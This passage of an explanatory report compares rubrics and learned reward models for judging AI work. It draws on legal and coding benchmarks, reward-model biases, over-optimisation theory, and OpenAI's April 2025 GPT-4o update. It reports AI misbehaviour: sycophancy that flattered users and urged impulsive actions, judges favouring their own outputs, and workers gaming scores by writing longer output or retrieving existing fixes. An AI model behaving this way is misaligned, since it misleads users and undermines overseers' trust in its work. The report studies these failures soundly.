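| Simplified scheme | 3 | 0.71 | 157 |
| Comparing pairs | 4 | 0.61 | 122 |
| Comparing pairs | 10 | 0.71 | 304 |
| Comparing pairs | about 19 | 0.74 | 568 |

Three quick marks predicted the other essay as well as ten comparisons did, in about half the time. Comparing two essays took 3.7 minutes, while marking one essay with the full scheme took 8.9 minutes, but each essay needed many comparisons. The differences in correlation between comparing and the simplified scheme were not statistically significant, partly because the methods used different essays. These times also exclude training and monitoring examiners.

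The head of strategy could try something similar with her five heat-pump studies. If several colleagues each graded every study on the quality of its analysis and the clarity of its memo, the average of their grades might be as useful as a round of comparisons. The grades would also show where each study was weak.

### Expert comparisons of office work

Patwardhan and colleagues also used comparisons for GDPval, their benchmark of office jobs. Their experts spent over an hour on the average comparison, whereas the lawyers spent about two minutes, so the GDPval experts' verdicts are less likely to rest on a first impression.

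The experts also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers sorted the explanations by type of failure. GPT-5 lost most often because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. If experts give reasons, comparisons can therefore provide some of the diagnosis people want from a rubric. The benchmark's main results didn't depend on rubrics, although other researchers have since written some for its tasks.

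Since an hour of an expert's time is expensive, the researchers also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. For each deliverable, the researchers recorded a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5, then calculated

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

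A tie therefore gets half credit against a clear preference, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automated grader scored about 16 points above 50%, and a second expert scored about 21 points above it.

The average also hides that the grader agreed less with experts about outputs from OpenAI's more capable models, which matters when comparing models from different companies. The researchers point to evidence that models tend to favour their own work. They also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks from the agreement figures because the grader often failed on them or was less reliable. Some needed internet access, and others needed programming languages that the grader couldn't run. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

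### From collecting judgments to building a scorer

The lawyers' results are evidence about how to ask experts for their judgment, but they don't show that a reward model would judge legal work better than a rubric. A developer can build either kind of scorer from comparisons of outputs or from scores. Comparisons can train a reward model, but they can also help set a rubric's weights or identify a missing criterion. Rubric scores can also train a model to give each output a single number.

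The Bradley–Terry model in *JudgmentBench* is a learned utility estimator only in a limited sense. It gives three numbers for each task, one each for excellent, good and intermediate work, and it can't score a new output because it doesn't use the text. If the head of strategy compared all ten pairs of her five heat-pump studies, the same kind of model would rank those five but couldn't score next year's. A reward model has to predict preferences from the text itself, and its predictions can be wrong even when the preferences are sound.

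*JudgmentBench* proposes but does not run an experiment that would train one reward model on the lawyers' preferences and another on their rubric scores, then test both on new tasks. The test would need pairs in which the weaker output is longer, because trained estimators can easily learn to reward length. In the original pairs, always picking the longer output would have matched a lawyer's choice about 67% of the time, while the majority choice of the other lawyers matched it 66% of the time.

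## Which picks better work from coding agents?

Developers often write tests that can check a code change, whereas legal work has no answer key. On a benchmark of bug fixes, rubrics written by an agent that had inspected the code picked more working fixes than a language model's overall judgments did. Compared with an estimator trained on test results, the rubrics did better on one worker's fixes and worse on another's.

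### Tests that neither scorer defines

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to that code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent never sees the tests used to check its patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others check that everything else still works. A patch counts as correct only if it passes them all.

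The project's own developers wrote these tests, so neither a rubric's author nor the annotators behind an estimator decided what success means. That makes the tests a useful gold score, though an incomplete one. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because the audited tasks were unusually hard, but the faulty ones found in the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation. For example, one test imports the function `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without that function fails.

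Incomplete work can also pass the tests. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. For 9.4% of its tasks, the audit's engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature. Tests also can't show how the agent found its fix. According to the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), one Qwen model retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of its attempts at training tasks, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall.

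Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's official fixes or task descriptions. A model that remembers a task's official fix may write a better rubric for that task than it could for a company's private code.

### Rubrics written from the repository

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each repository and write a rubric of yes/no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. The criteria covered four aspects:

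- **File change:** whether the edits are in the right places and no larger than necessary.
- **Spec alignment:** whether the patch does what the issue asks.
- **Integrity:** whether the patch avoids weakening tests or making unrelated changes.
- **Runtime:** whether the code should behave as intended when it runs.

GPT-5 then read the issue and each patch and decided which criteria the patch met, without running any code. Two worker models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, each produced 16 patches per task for best-of-N selection. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

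| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| One overall judgment | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Even a perfect choice of patch would leave many tasks unsolved, because none of their 16 patches works. The rubrics achieved 63% and 56% of the possible improvement over random choice, and the overall judgments achieved 50% and 41%.

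Raghavendra and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to rate each patch's correctness between 0 and 1, and called this overall judge a patch classifier. They did not fit it to preferences or test results, so it was not a learned utility estimator. The judge saw only the issue and the patch, whereas the rubric's author had explored the repository. The rubric's advantage could therefore come from splitting the judgment into criteria or from the extra information.

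When Sonnet 4.5 wrote its rubrics from the issue alone, without access to the repository, the pass rate fell by 4.0 points to 36.6% on Qwen3-32B's patches and by 1.4 points to 52.8% on Qwen3-Coder's. Repository access therefore accounts for all of the rubric's advantage over the overall judgment on Qwen3-32B's patches, and about a third of it on Qwen3-Coder's. These differences are small, since each pass rate is based on 500 tasks and has a standard error of about two points, although testing both methods on the same patches makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

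For one issue, a rubric written without access to the repository included the criterion that the patch "targets code paths handling relational operators", which is hard to check from a patch alone. The rubric written with access required a specific new method in a named class. That is easier to check, but a correct patch that works differently would lose the points.

The pass rate depended more on which model wrote the rubric than on which model judged patches against it. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics written by the strongest models gave a pass rate of about 54%, while those written by Qwen3-32B gave about 43%, below the 50.2% from GPT-5's overall judgment. Across different judges, the pass rate ranged from 52.6% with GPT-5-mini to 55.0% with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. A rubric by Sonnet 4.5 cost about 25 cents per task, and checking a patch against it cost about a third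 of a cent.

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two trained scorers, both copies of Qwen3-32B. They trained one as a classifier to predict whether a patch would pass its tests, using 4,696 patches with known results, and the other to write rubrics by imitating 2,000 of Sonnet 4.5's sessions. The rubric writer led to substantially better choices, but it could explore the repository and had learned from a stronger model. The classifier may also have had too little data. Shum and colleagues, who trained the estimator SWE-RM on test results, found that adding candidates generally improved selection when they trained on over 20,000 examples, but could make it worse when they trained on fewer than 5,000.

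### When tests and rubrics disagree

Raghavendra and colleagues took a sample of 100 tasks and asked GPT-5 to review the cases where a patch passed every test but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, which they counted as a rejection. GPT-5 judged 54% of these rejections useful, most often because the patch had missed the underlying cause or an edge case. The other 46% included rejections based on criteria that required one particular way of fixing the bug or that repeated each other. GPT-5 had also applied the rubrics, so it was partly reviewing its own verdicts.

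One useful objection concerned a patch for Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when users saved certain figures containing a small inset chart. The patch stopped the crash by returning a box of zero size, and it passed the tests, but the page layout then ignored the inset. The patch lost points because the rubric required the inset to keep its position and size.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* and found mistakes in both the tests and the scoring. For a crash caused by an out-of-range year in Django, a web framework, 13 of 15 agents treated the year like any other malformed date. Nine of their patches got full marks from the rubric, but none passed the tests, which required the exact text "0-0-0" that the issue never mentions. Another patch scored 0.943 even though it contained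 a malformed line that caused an error when the program loaded. The judge also gave three patches 0.76 and a fourth 0.24, although all four made effectively the same change to a setting and nothing else.

Across 7,291 patches from 15 agents, the rubrics usually agreed with the tests. On the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, a passing patch scored higher than a failing one 82.6% of the time, averaged over tasks and counting ties as half. The researchers had used test results from 85 of the 500 tasks to improve the instructions for writing rubrics, but excluding those tasks raised the figure to 83.8%.

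Passing patches that resembled the official fix scored above failing ones on the rubrics 87.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% for passing patches written differently. Gerek and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the rubrics' author remembered the official fixes or wrote overly specific criteria. Even the official fixes averaged only 0.81 on their own rubrics, and about one in eleven scored below 0.5.

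Good patches are also harder to recognise when they come from a strong agent. Passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than failing ones for the weakest of the 15 agents, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest. For comparison, having the same model write a new rubric changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average, although part of that change may shift all patches for a task equally.

Rubrics seem more reliable for ranking agents than for choosing one agent's best patch, because averaging cancels many of the errors, as it did with the lawyers' pooled judgments. Gerek and colleagues ranked the 15 agents by the average scores of their failing patches, and the order almost matched the ranking by pass rate (rank correlation 0.968). In *The Verification Horizon*, a rubric judge assessed web pages built by eight models. It ranked the models much as people did (rank correlations of 0.81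 to 0.91) but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, though ties may explain part of that low agreement.

### A critic trained on real use

Developers want a patch to pass tests, but they also want code that they can review and maintain, and that saves them work. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator, which they call a critic, on records of people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared the work finished.

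Developers rarely say whether a segment went well, so Wang and colleagues used two indirect signs of success. One was whether the project accepted the pull request, the proposed change that the segment contributed to. The other was code survival:

code survival = lines from the segment that remain in the final accepted change / all lines the segment added or modified

If an agent writes 100 lines and 80 remain, code survival is 0.8. Pull request acceptance gives every contributing segment the same label, but code survival separates segments whose code lasted from those whose code someone replaced. It is only a proxy for quality, since a bad line can survive because nobody noticed it. Only about 4% of segments had a code-survival label, and 6% had an acceptance label.

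To learn from the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 label every segment for 24 behavioural features. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's next message, if there is one, such as a correction or a request to undo the work. Two describe technical failures, such as a network outage. The critic, a model with 4 billion parameters, then learned to predict both the features and the probability of success. The researchers call the features Critic Rubrics, but use them as extra training data rather than as a weighted checklist. The critic picks work only by its predicted probability of success.

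Wang and colleagues measured the critics by AUC, the probability that a successful example scores higher than an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45 for code survival and 0.48 for accepted pull requests. A critic trained on real use reached 0.65 for code survival, and 0.69 when it also learned the 24 features.

The researchers conclude that passing tests is a poor guide to success in real use. The features support this, since incomplete work lowered the pass rate on SWE-bench by 21 percentage points but made almost no difference to success in real use. However, the benchmark-trained critic also chose badly on SWE-bench itself, where its best-of-8 choices passed 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. It may have had too little training data (only 4,238 attempts), as Shum and colleagues' results suggest.

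### What the 15.9-point gain measures

In Wang and colleagues' main selection result, their best critic raised the pass rate from 57.9% to 73.8%, a gain of 15.9 points, when it chose among eight attempts. This covers only the 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which at least one attempt passed and at least one failed. The choice makes no difference on the other tasks, so the gain over all 500 is about 4.7 points. They also report 77.8% against 73.2% for random choice, apparently for the full benchmark, which fits that estimate.

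Four of the eight attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows each critic's gain over random choice, in percentage points, on tasks with mixed results.

| Critic trained on | Sonnet, best of 4 | Opus, best of 4 | Both, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Real use, success labels only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Real use, success labels and 24 features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

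Without the features, the critic trained on real use helped with Sonnet's attempts but did worse than chance on Opus's. Adding the features made it help with both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic learns from the features about behaviour that matters whichever model does the work. The evidence is thin, since a gain of 2.6 points represents at most four tasks. Two other versions of the critic, which learned the same features but treated code survival differently, scored −1.2 and +0.4 on Opus's attempts.

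The gain is much larger when the critic chooses from both workers' attempts: it is 14.8 points even with only four candidates. Part of that gain may come from telling the stronger worker's attempts from the weaker one's. A developer with eight attempts from a single worker should expect a smaller gain.

### Both kinds of scorer on the same patches

The two studies together suggest that detailed information about how a patch can fail helps a scorer pick better patches, whether a judge uses it as a checklist or a model learns from it. They don't show which kind of scorer is better, because they used different workers and baselines, and neither tested the other's method.

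*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng et al., 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B each made eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks, and several scorers chose among the same attempts. The table shows how often the chosen attempt passed and how often at least two attempts tied for the top score.

| Scorer | Nemotron | Qwen | Ties, Nemotron | Ties, Qwen |
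|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% | – | – |
| Judge with the 24 OpenHands features | 58.4% | 62.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Older OpenHands critic, first 80 steps | 59.6% | 64.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% | 17.8% | 18.0% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 62.8% | 65.6% | 57.2% | 88.8% |
| Rubric written after seeing the attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 31.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% | – | – |

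Agentic Rubrics beat SWE-RM by six tasks on Nemotron's attempts and lost by ten on Qwen's. With differences this small, neither method is clearly better. Repeating the experiment with new attempts would have shown how much of these differences was luck, but Yao and colleagues considered it too expensive.

Both methods did worse here than in the studies that introduced them. Agentic Rubrics achieved 24% and 8% of the possible improvement over random choice. The worker models wrote and applied their own rubrics, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In Shum and colleagues' tests, SWE-RM raised the pass rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. But in those tests it could choose from 32 attempts, and much of its training data came from Qwen3-Coder models.

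Agentic Rubrics often couldn't identify a single best patch, because it gave the top score to more than one of Qwen's attempts on nearly nine in ten tasks. SWE-RM tied much less often, so a developer could use it to break the rubrics' ties.

Writing the rubric after seeing the attempts worked better, since it could then include criteria on which they differed. This method beat SWE-RM and Agentic Rubrics for both workers. Yao and colleagues also tested a method that scores unfinished attempts and continues only the promising ones. Its rubrics draw on lessons from other tasks where the judge's scores had disagreed with the test results. This second method reached 67.6% for Nemotron and 71.4% for Qwen, but it also changed which attempts the workers completed, so the improvement doesn't come from scoring alone.

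A prompted judge that used the 24 OpenHands features as a checklist did no better than chance. The features are the same for every task, so they may miss what makes one patch for a particular bug better than another. Their benefit in Wang and colleagues' study may depend on training a critic with them.

A comparison between a rubric and an estimator trained on developers' choices is still missing. SWE-RM learned from test results and the experiment then used tests to judge it, so its score doesn't measure how well an estimator can learn what developers prefer. The OpenHands critic in the table is an older model that also learned from test results, not the one trained on real use. A fuller experiment would have a rubric and an estimator trained on developers' choices select from the same patches, then check which patches developers kept. The Qwen Team already has suitable data, having labelled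 535,737 rounds of conversation between its company's engineers and a coding assistant by whether the engineer's reply was positive, negative or neutral. But *The Verification Horizon* describes using those labels to train the worker directly, without a reward model.

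## What are the risks of letting a learned utility estimator judge quality?

An estimator trained on developers' choices would also learn any surface features that correlated with those choices, such as length, even if they didn't affect whether the code works. Such errors may do little harm when the estimator scores ordinary work, but using its scores for selection or training makes them worse.

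### Length, layout, confidence and agreement

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how far surface cues sway a scorer. The researchers had a language model rewrite chatbot answers, each time making the answer longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering to the user or vaguer. Each rewrite was meant to keep everything else the same. For each cue, they showed 100 pairs of answers to four reward models, three prompted judges and three people per pair.

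The reward models preferred the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. Across the five cues, their choices conflicted with the majority vote of three people in 39.4% of cases. Votes that small are noisy, so even a perfect scorer would sometimes have conflicted with them, but noise doesn't explain why the cues correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

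Reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs when the cue was a list, which people also liked, but in more than half when it was jargon or vagueness. Prompted judges preferred the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people and reward models each preferred it about 50% of the time.

Some of these preferences probably came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons that the reward models had learned from, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. A model can turn a modest tendency like this into a strong one because lists and jargon are easier to detect than quality.

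Developers have known for years that reward models tend to prefer longer answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between a wrong answer to a school maths question and a correct one. The correct answer was either concise, at about 170 words, or padded to about 480. The oldest model chose the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove this preference, chose it less often when it was padded.

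All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Even a wrong answer scored higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which otherwise identical answers scored higher when they stated higher confidence. A heat-pump memo that gives an honest range could therefore score lower than one that gives a single confident figure.

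*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language-model judges and two reward models with developers' own choices in code completion inside an editor, edits requested by the developer, and chat. The table shows how often the best scorer of each kind matched the developer, and how often a majority of human annotators did on a sample of 30 pairs.

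| Setting | Best judge | Better reward model | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Requested edits | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 53.4% | 70.0% |

The judges' figures leave out pairs on which a judge changed its verdict when the two outputs swapped places. This inflates their figures, since the pairs left out are probably the hardest. The reward models always gave the same verdict in either order, so their figures cover every pair. Both reward models were small, with 0.4 billion and about 2 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

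Mittal and colleagues then had a language model judge which output was better on each of several qualities, and used regression to estimate how much each quality influenced developers and scorers. They found significant gaps between the two groups on eight qualities. In chat, the scorers rated longer explanations of the code higher, while developers preferred shorter ones and solutions fitted to their problem. In the editor, the scorers gave too little weight to explicit, readable code. The size of each gap is uncertain because there were only about 500 pairs per setting.

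### Work that resembles the scorer's own

A scorer built on a language model may also favour work written in that model's style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that language model evaluators favour their own text. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks drawn from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). This matters for prompted judges because developers often use the same few leading models as both worker and judge.

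Each reward model starts from a language model that could have written the work being scored. Fein and colleagues found that reward models systematically score answers higher or lower depending on how closely the answers resemble the style of particular language models. They also cite evidence from *RewardBench 2* that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. If two of the five heat-pump agents come from the same model family as the estimator, the head of strategy can't treat a narrow win by either as evidence of a better study.

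### Why the score doesn't reveal the cue

A reward model's score is a single sum, and different contributions can add up to the same total. Suppose study A scores 2.1 and study B scores 1.1. A's one-point lead could come from 0.9 for better arithmetic and 0.1 for tidier headings, or the reverse, and the predicted preference would be the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSPF*, a method for combining reward models, that a rise in overall preference can therefore hide a decline in one quality.

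An analyst can recover some of the missing information by experiment. She removes the headings from study A and scores it again, and the drop in score is an estimate of how much the headings contributed. The edit must not change anything else, which is hard to ensure when a language model does the rewriting. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each answer twice, once to add the cue and once to remove it, so that both versions in a pair had the side effects of rewriting.

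Fein and colleagues looked inside the model instead. They averaged the hidden states of hedged answers and of direct ones and took the difference, which gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the hidden state h before the last layer computed the score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This method reduced biases toward length, hedging and the order of answer options without significantly lowering the models' accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked poorly for flattery and resemblance to a particular model's style, which don't seem to lie along a single direction. Someone also has to suspect a cue and collect examples of it before the method can be applied.

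### What accuracy on held-out comparisons proves

High accuracy on comparisons held back from training shows that the estimator can predict the same people's choices on outputs of the same kind, but not why they made those choices. If length correlates with preference in the training data, it also does in the held-out data, so an estimator can score well by relying on length. In JudgmentBench's legal comparisons, always choosing the longer output would have matched a lawyer's choice about two-thirds of the time.

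Public benchmarks test scorers on outputs with a known right answer. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the scorer must pick the one good answer from four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

To test whether the benchmark predicts how well a reward model selects answers, its creators had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions on mathematics, coding, facts and instruction-following. Benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The models ranged from weak to very strong, which tends to raise a correlation, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing between two good models. Most of the tasks also had answers that a program could check, unlike a market study.

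Benchmark scores were much less closely linked to the results of training. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same worker by reinforcement learning. Poor reward models produced weak workers, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. The exceptions were reward models built on a different base model from the worker, or trained on different kinds of prompt. Some of these produced much weaker workers despite top benchmark scores.

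Other work has also found that a reward model's benchmark scores don't always predict training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that RewardBench scores were a fair guide overall, but that a reward model's particular weaknesses mattered more. Workers trained on the smallest reward model raised their scores by writing longer outputs, while the output length of those trained on the largest stayed much steadier.

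*R-Align* (2026) trained the same worker with each of two generative reward models that had similar benchmark results. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, the worker kept improving when it was trained with one model, but with the other, RRM-32B, its average score collapsed. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought both runs were going well.

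Benchmarks have so far predicted little about how well reward models perform in use when quality depends on an individual's taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) correlated benchmark rankings of reward models with their rankings in actual use. Its own benchmark had the highest rank correlations, 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for training, while two older datasets had correlations of 0.14 or less. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, so the differences could be due to chance.

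Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors in a reward are harmless or even helpful during training, and it proposes accuracy measures that account for an error's likely harm. These were better than plain accuracy at predicting which reward model would train the best worker, though the paper still calls reliable evaluation an open problem. An estimator that gives almost the same score to every attempt at a task also leaves the training algorithm little to learn from, even if it ranks the attempts correctly.

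A more direct test is to have the estimator choose among the worker's own outputs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied scorers of text about images, found that scorers with higher accuracy on preference pairs didn't always make better best-of-N choices. Retraining a scorer on checked outputs from the worker improved its selection of captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have rejected the scorer that chose better captions.

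### How selection magnifies errors

Over-optimisation begins with ordinary bad luck. Suppose an estimator's score equals true utility plus a random error. Over many outputs the errors average out, but the output with the highest score is likely to be one whose error was positive. If true utility and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in true utility is

gain in score × Var(utility) / (Var(utility) + Var(error))

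When the variance of the estimator's error equals the variance of true quality, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Selecting more strictly for high scores still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises the score.

Quality falls only if the estimator's errors get worse among the highest-scoring outputs. Longer heat-pump memos may well be better within the ordinary range, but the highest-scoring memo out of a thousand may be so long that the board won't read it. The estimator's training data had no comparisons that would teach it to score such a memo lower. Training the worker on these scores makes the problem worse than selection does, because the worker learns to produce more outputs of this kind, until most of its work is unlike anything the estimator learned from.

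Gao and colleagues measured the fall in 2022. They optimised against proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and followed both the proxy score and the score from the larger gold model that had supplied the labels. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from the original worker, the formulas that fitted the gold score were

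best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

The table shows results from the best-of-N formula for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, using KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

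| Outputs to choose from (N) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The gain peaks where d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Choosing from 10,000 outputs gives about the same quality as choosing from 8, but requires generating 1,250 times as many. On these numbers, the head of strategy, with five studies, is well short of the peak, so her risk comes mostly from the errors the estimator already has.

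In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxies and more training data raised the highest gold score that optimisation could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger worker gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

The effect also appears with newer models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in best-of-N selection with N up to 405. The outputs chosen by the plain Bradley–Terry model had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold scores came from another learned model, so the comparison did not check the result against human judgments.

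### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues' formulas left one practical question open, because α and β didn't vary with the amount of training data in any simple way. Aouad and colleagues addressed it in September 2026. They proved that for M comparisons and a permitted drift of K, measured as KL, no method of selection or training can achieve an expected gain above

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

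Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the chance that an output is a candidate answer to the task.

The second limit follows from the number of relevant outputs in the comparisons. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new task. The comparisons contain no information about any other output, so the most a developer can do is find the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution grows no faster than √(2 ln n), and setting n = 2pM gives the formula.

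Extra comparisons therefore bring steeply diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter. The permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling the drift requires squaring the number of comparisons. Allowing less drift than this wastes information, while allowing more can't bring any further gain and may do harm. The theorem doesn't establish how fast quality would fall with excess drift.

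The proof treats outputs as unrelated, but a real reward model generalises from one text to another. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the law on reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each reward model, they found the best gain across all N up to 8,192. With the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

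Plain ln M did nearly as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied tasks. They selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed worker, and they leave training a worker and using human preferences to future work.

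### Errors among the best outputs

Where an estimator makes errors can matter more than how many it makes. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that errors among the highest-scoring outputs largely determine the result of training. The trained worker produces each output in proportion to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/b), where r is the score and b is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the worker's original behavior. When b is small, this factor makes the top-scoring outputs far more likely than the rest, so the result depends almost entirely on how the estimator ranks those outputs.

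Best-of-N selection has the same property. Suppose we measure an output's quality by its percentile rank among the worker's ordinary outputs, from 0 to 1. One estimator orders the best half correctly but reverses the worst half, and another does the opposite. Both put 75% of random pairs in the right order, so they would score the same on a benchmark of random pairs. The table gives the average quality of the output each one selects.

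| Outputs to choose from | Perfect estimator | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

An estimator that ranks the top half of outputs in reverse order helps at first and then loses almost all of its benefit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated that an estimator comes close to the ideal result at moderate drift if it ranks the best 10% of outputs correctly, even if it misorders the rest.

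The theory assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally good outputs always get the same score. It therefore leaves out surface cues, which can raise the score of bad work into the top group. It still explains why a developer should use scarce expert time to compare excellent outputs with very good ones. These comparisons are also the hardest to collect, because the worker seldom produces outputs that good.

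### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which an optimised signal went wrong in a product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

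The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI's checks mostly failed to catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who trialled the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive numbers. Those numbers came partly from the same kind of user approval that the new signal rewarded, so they weren't an independent check. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

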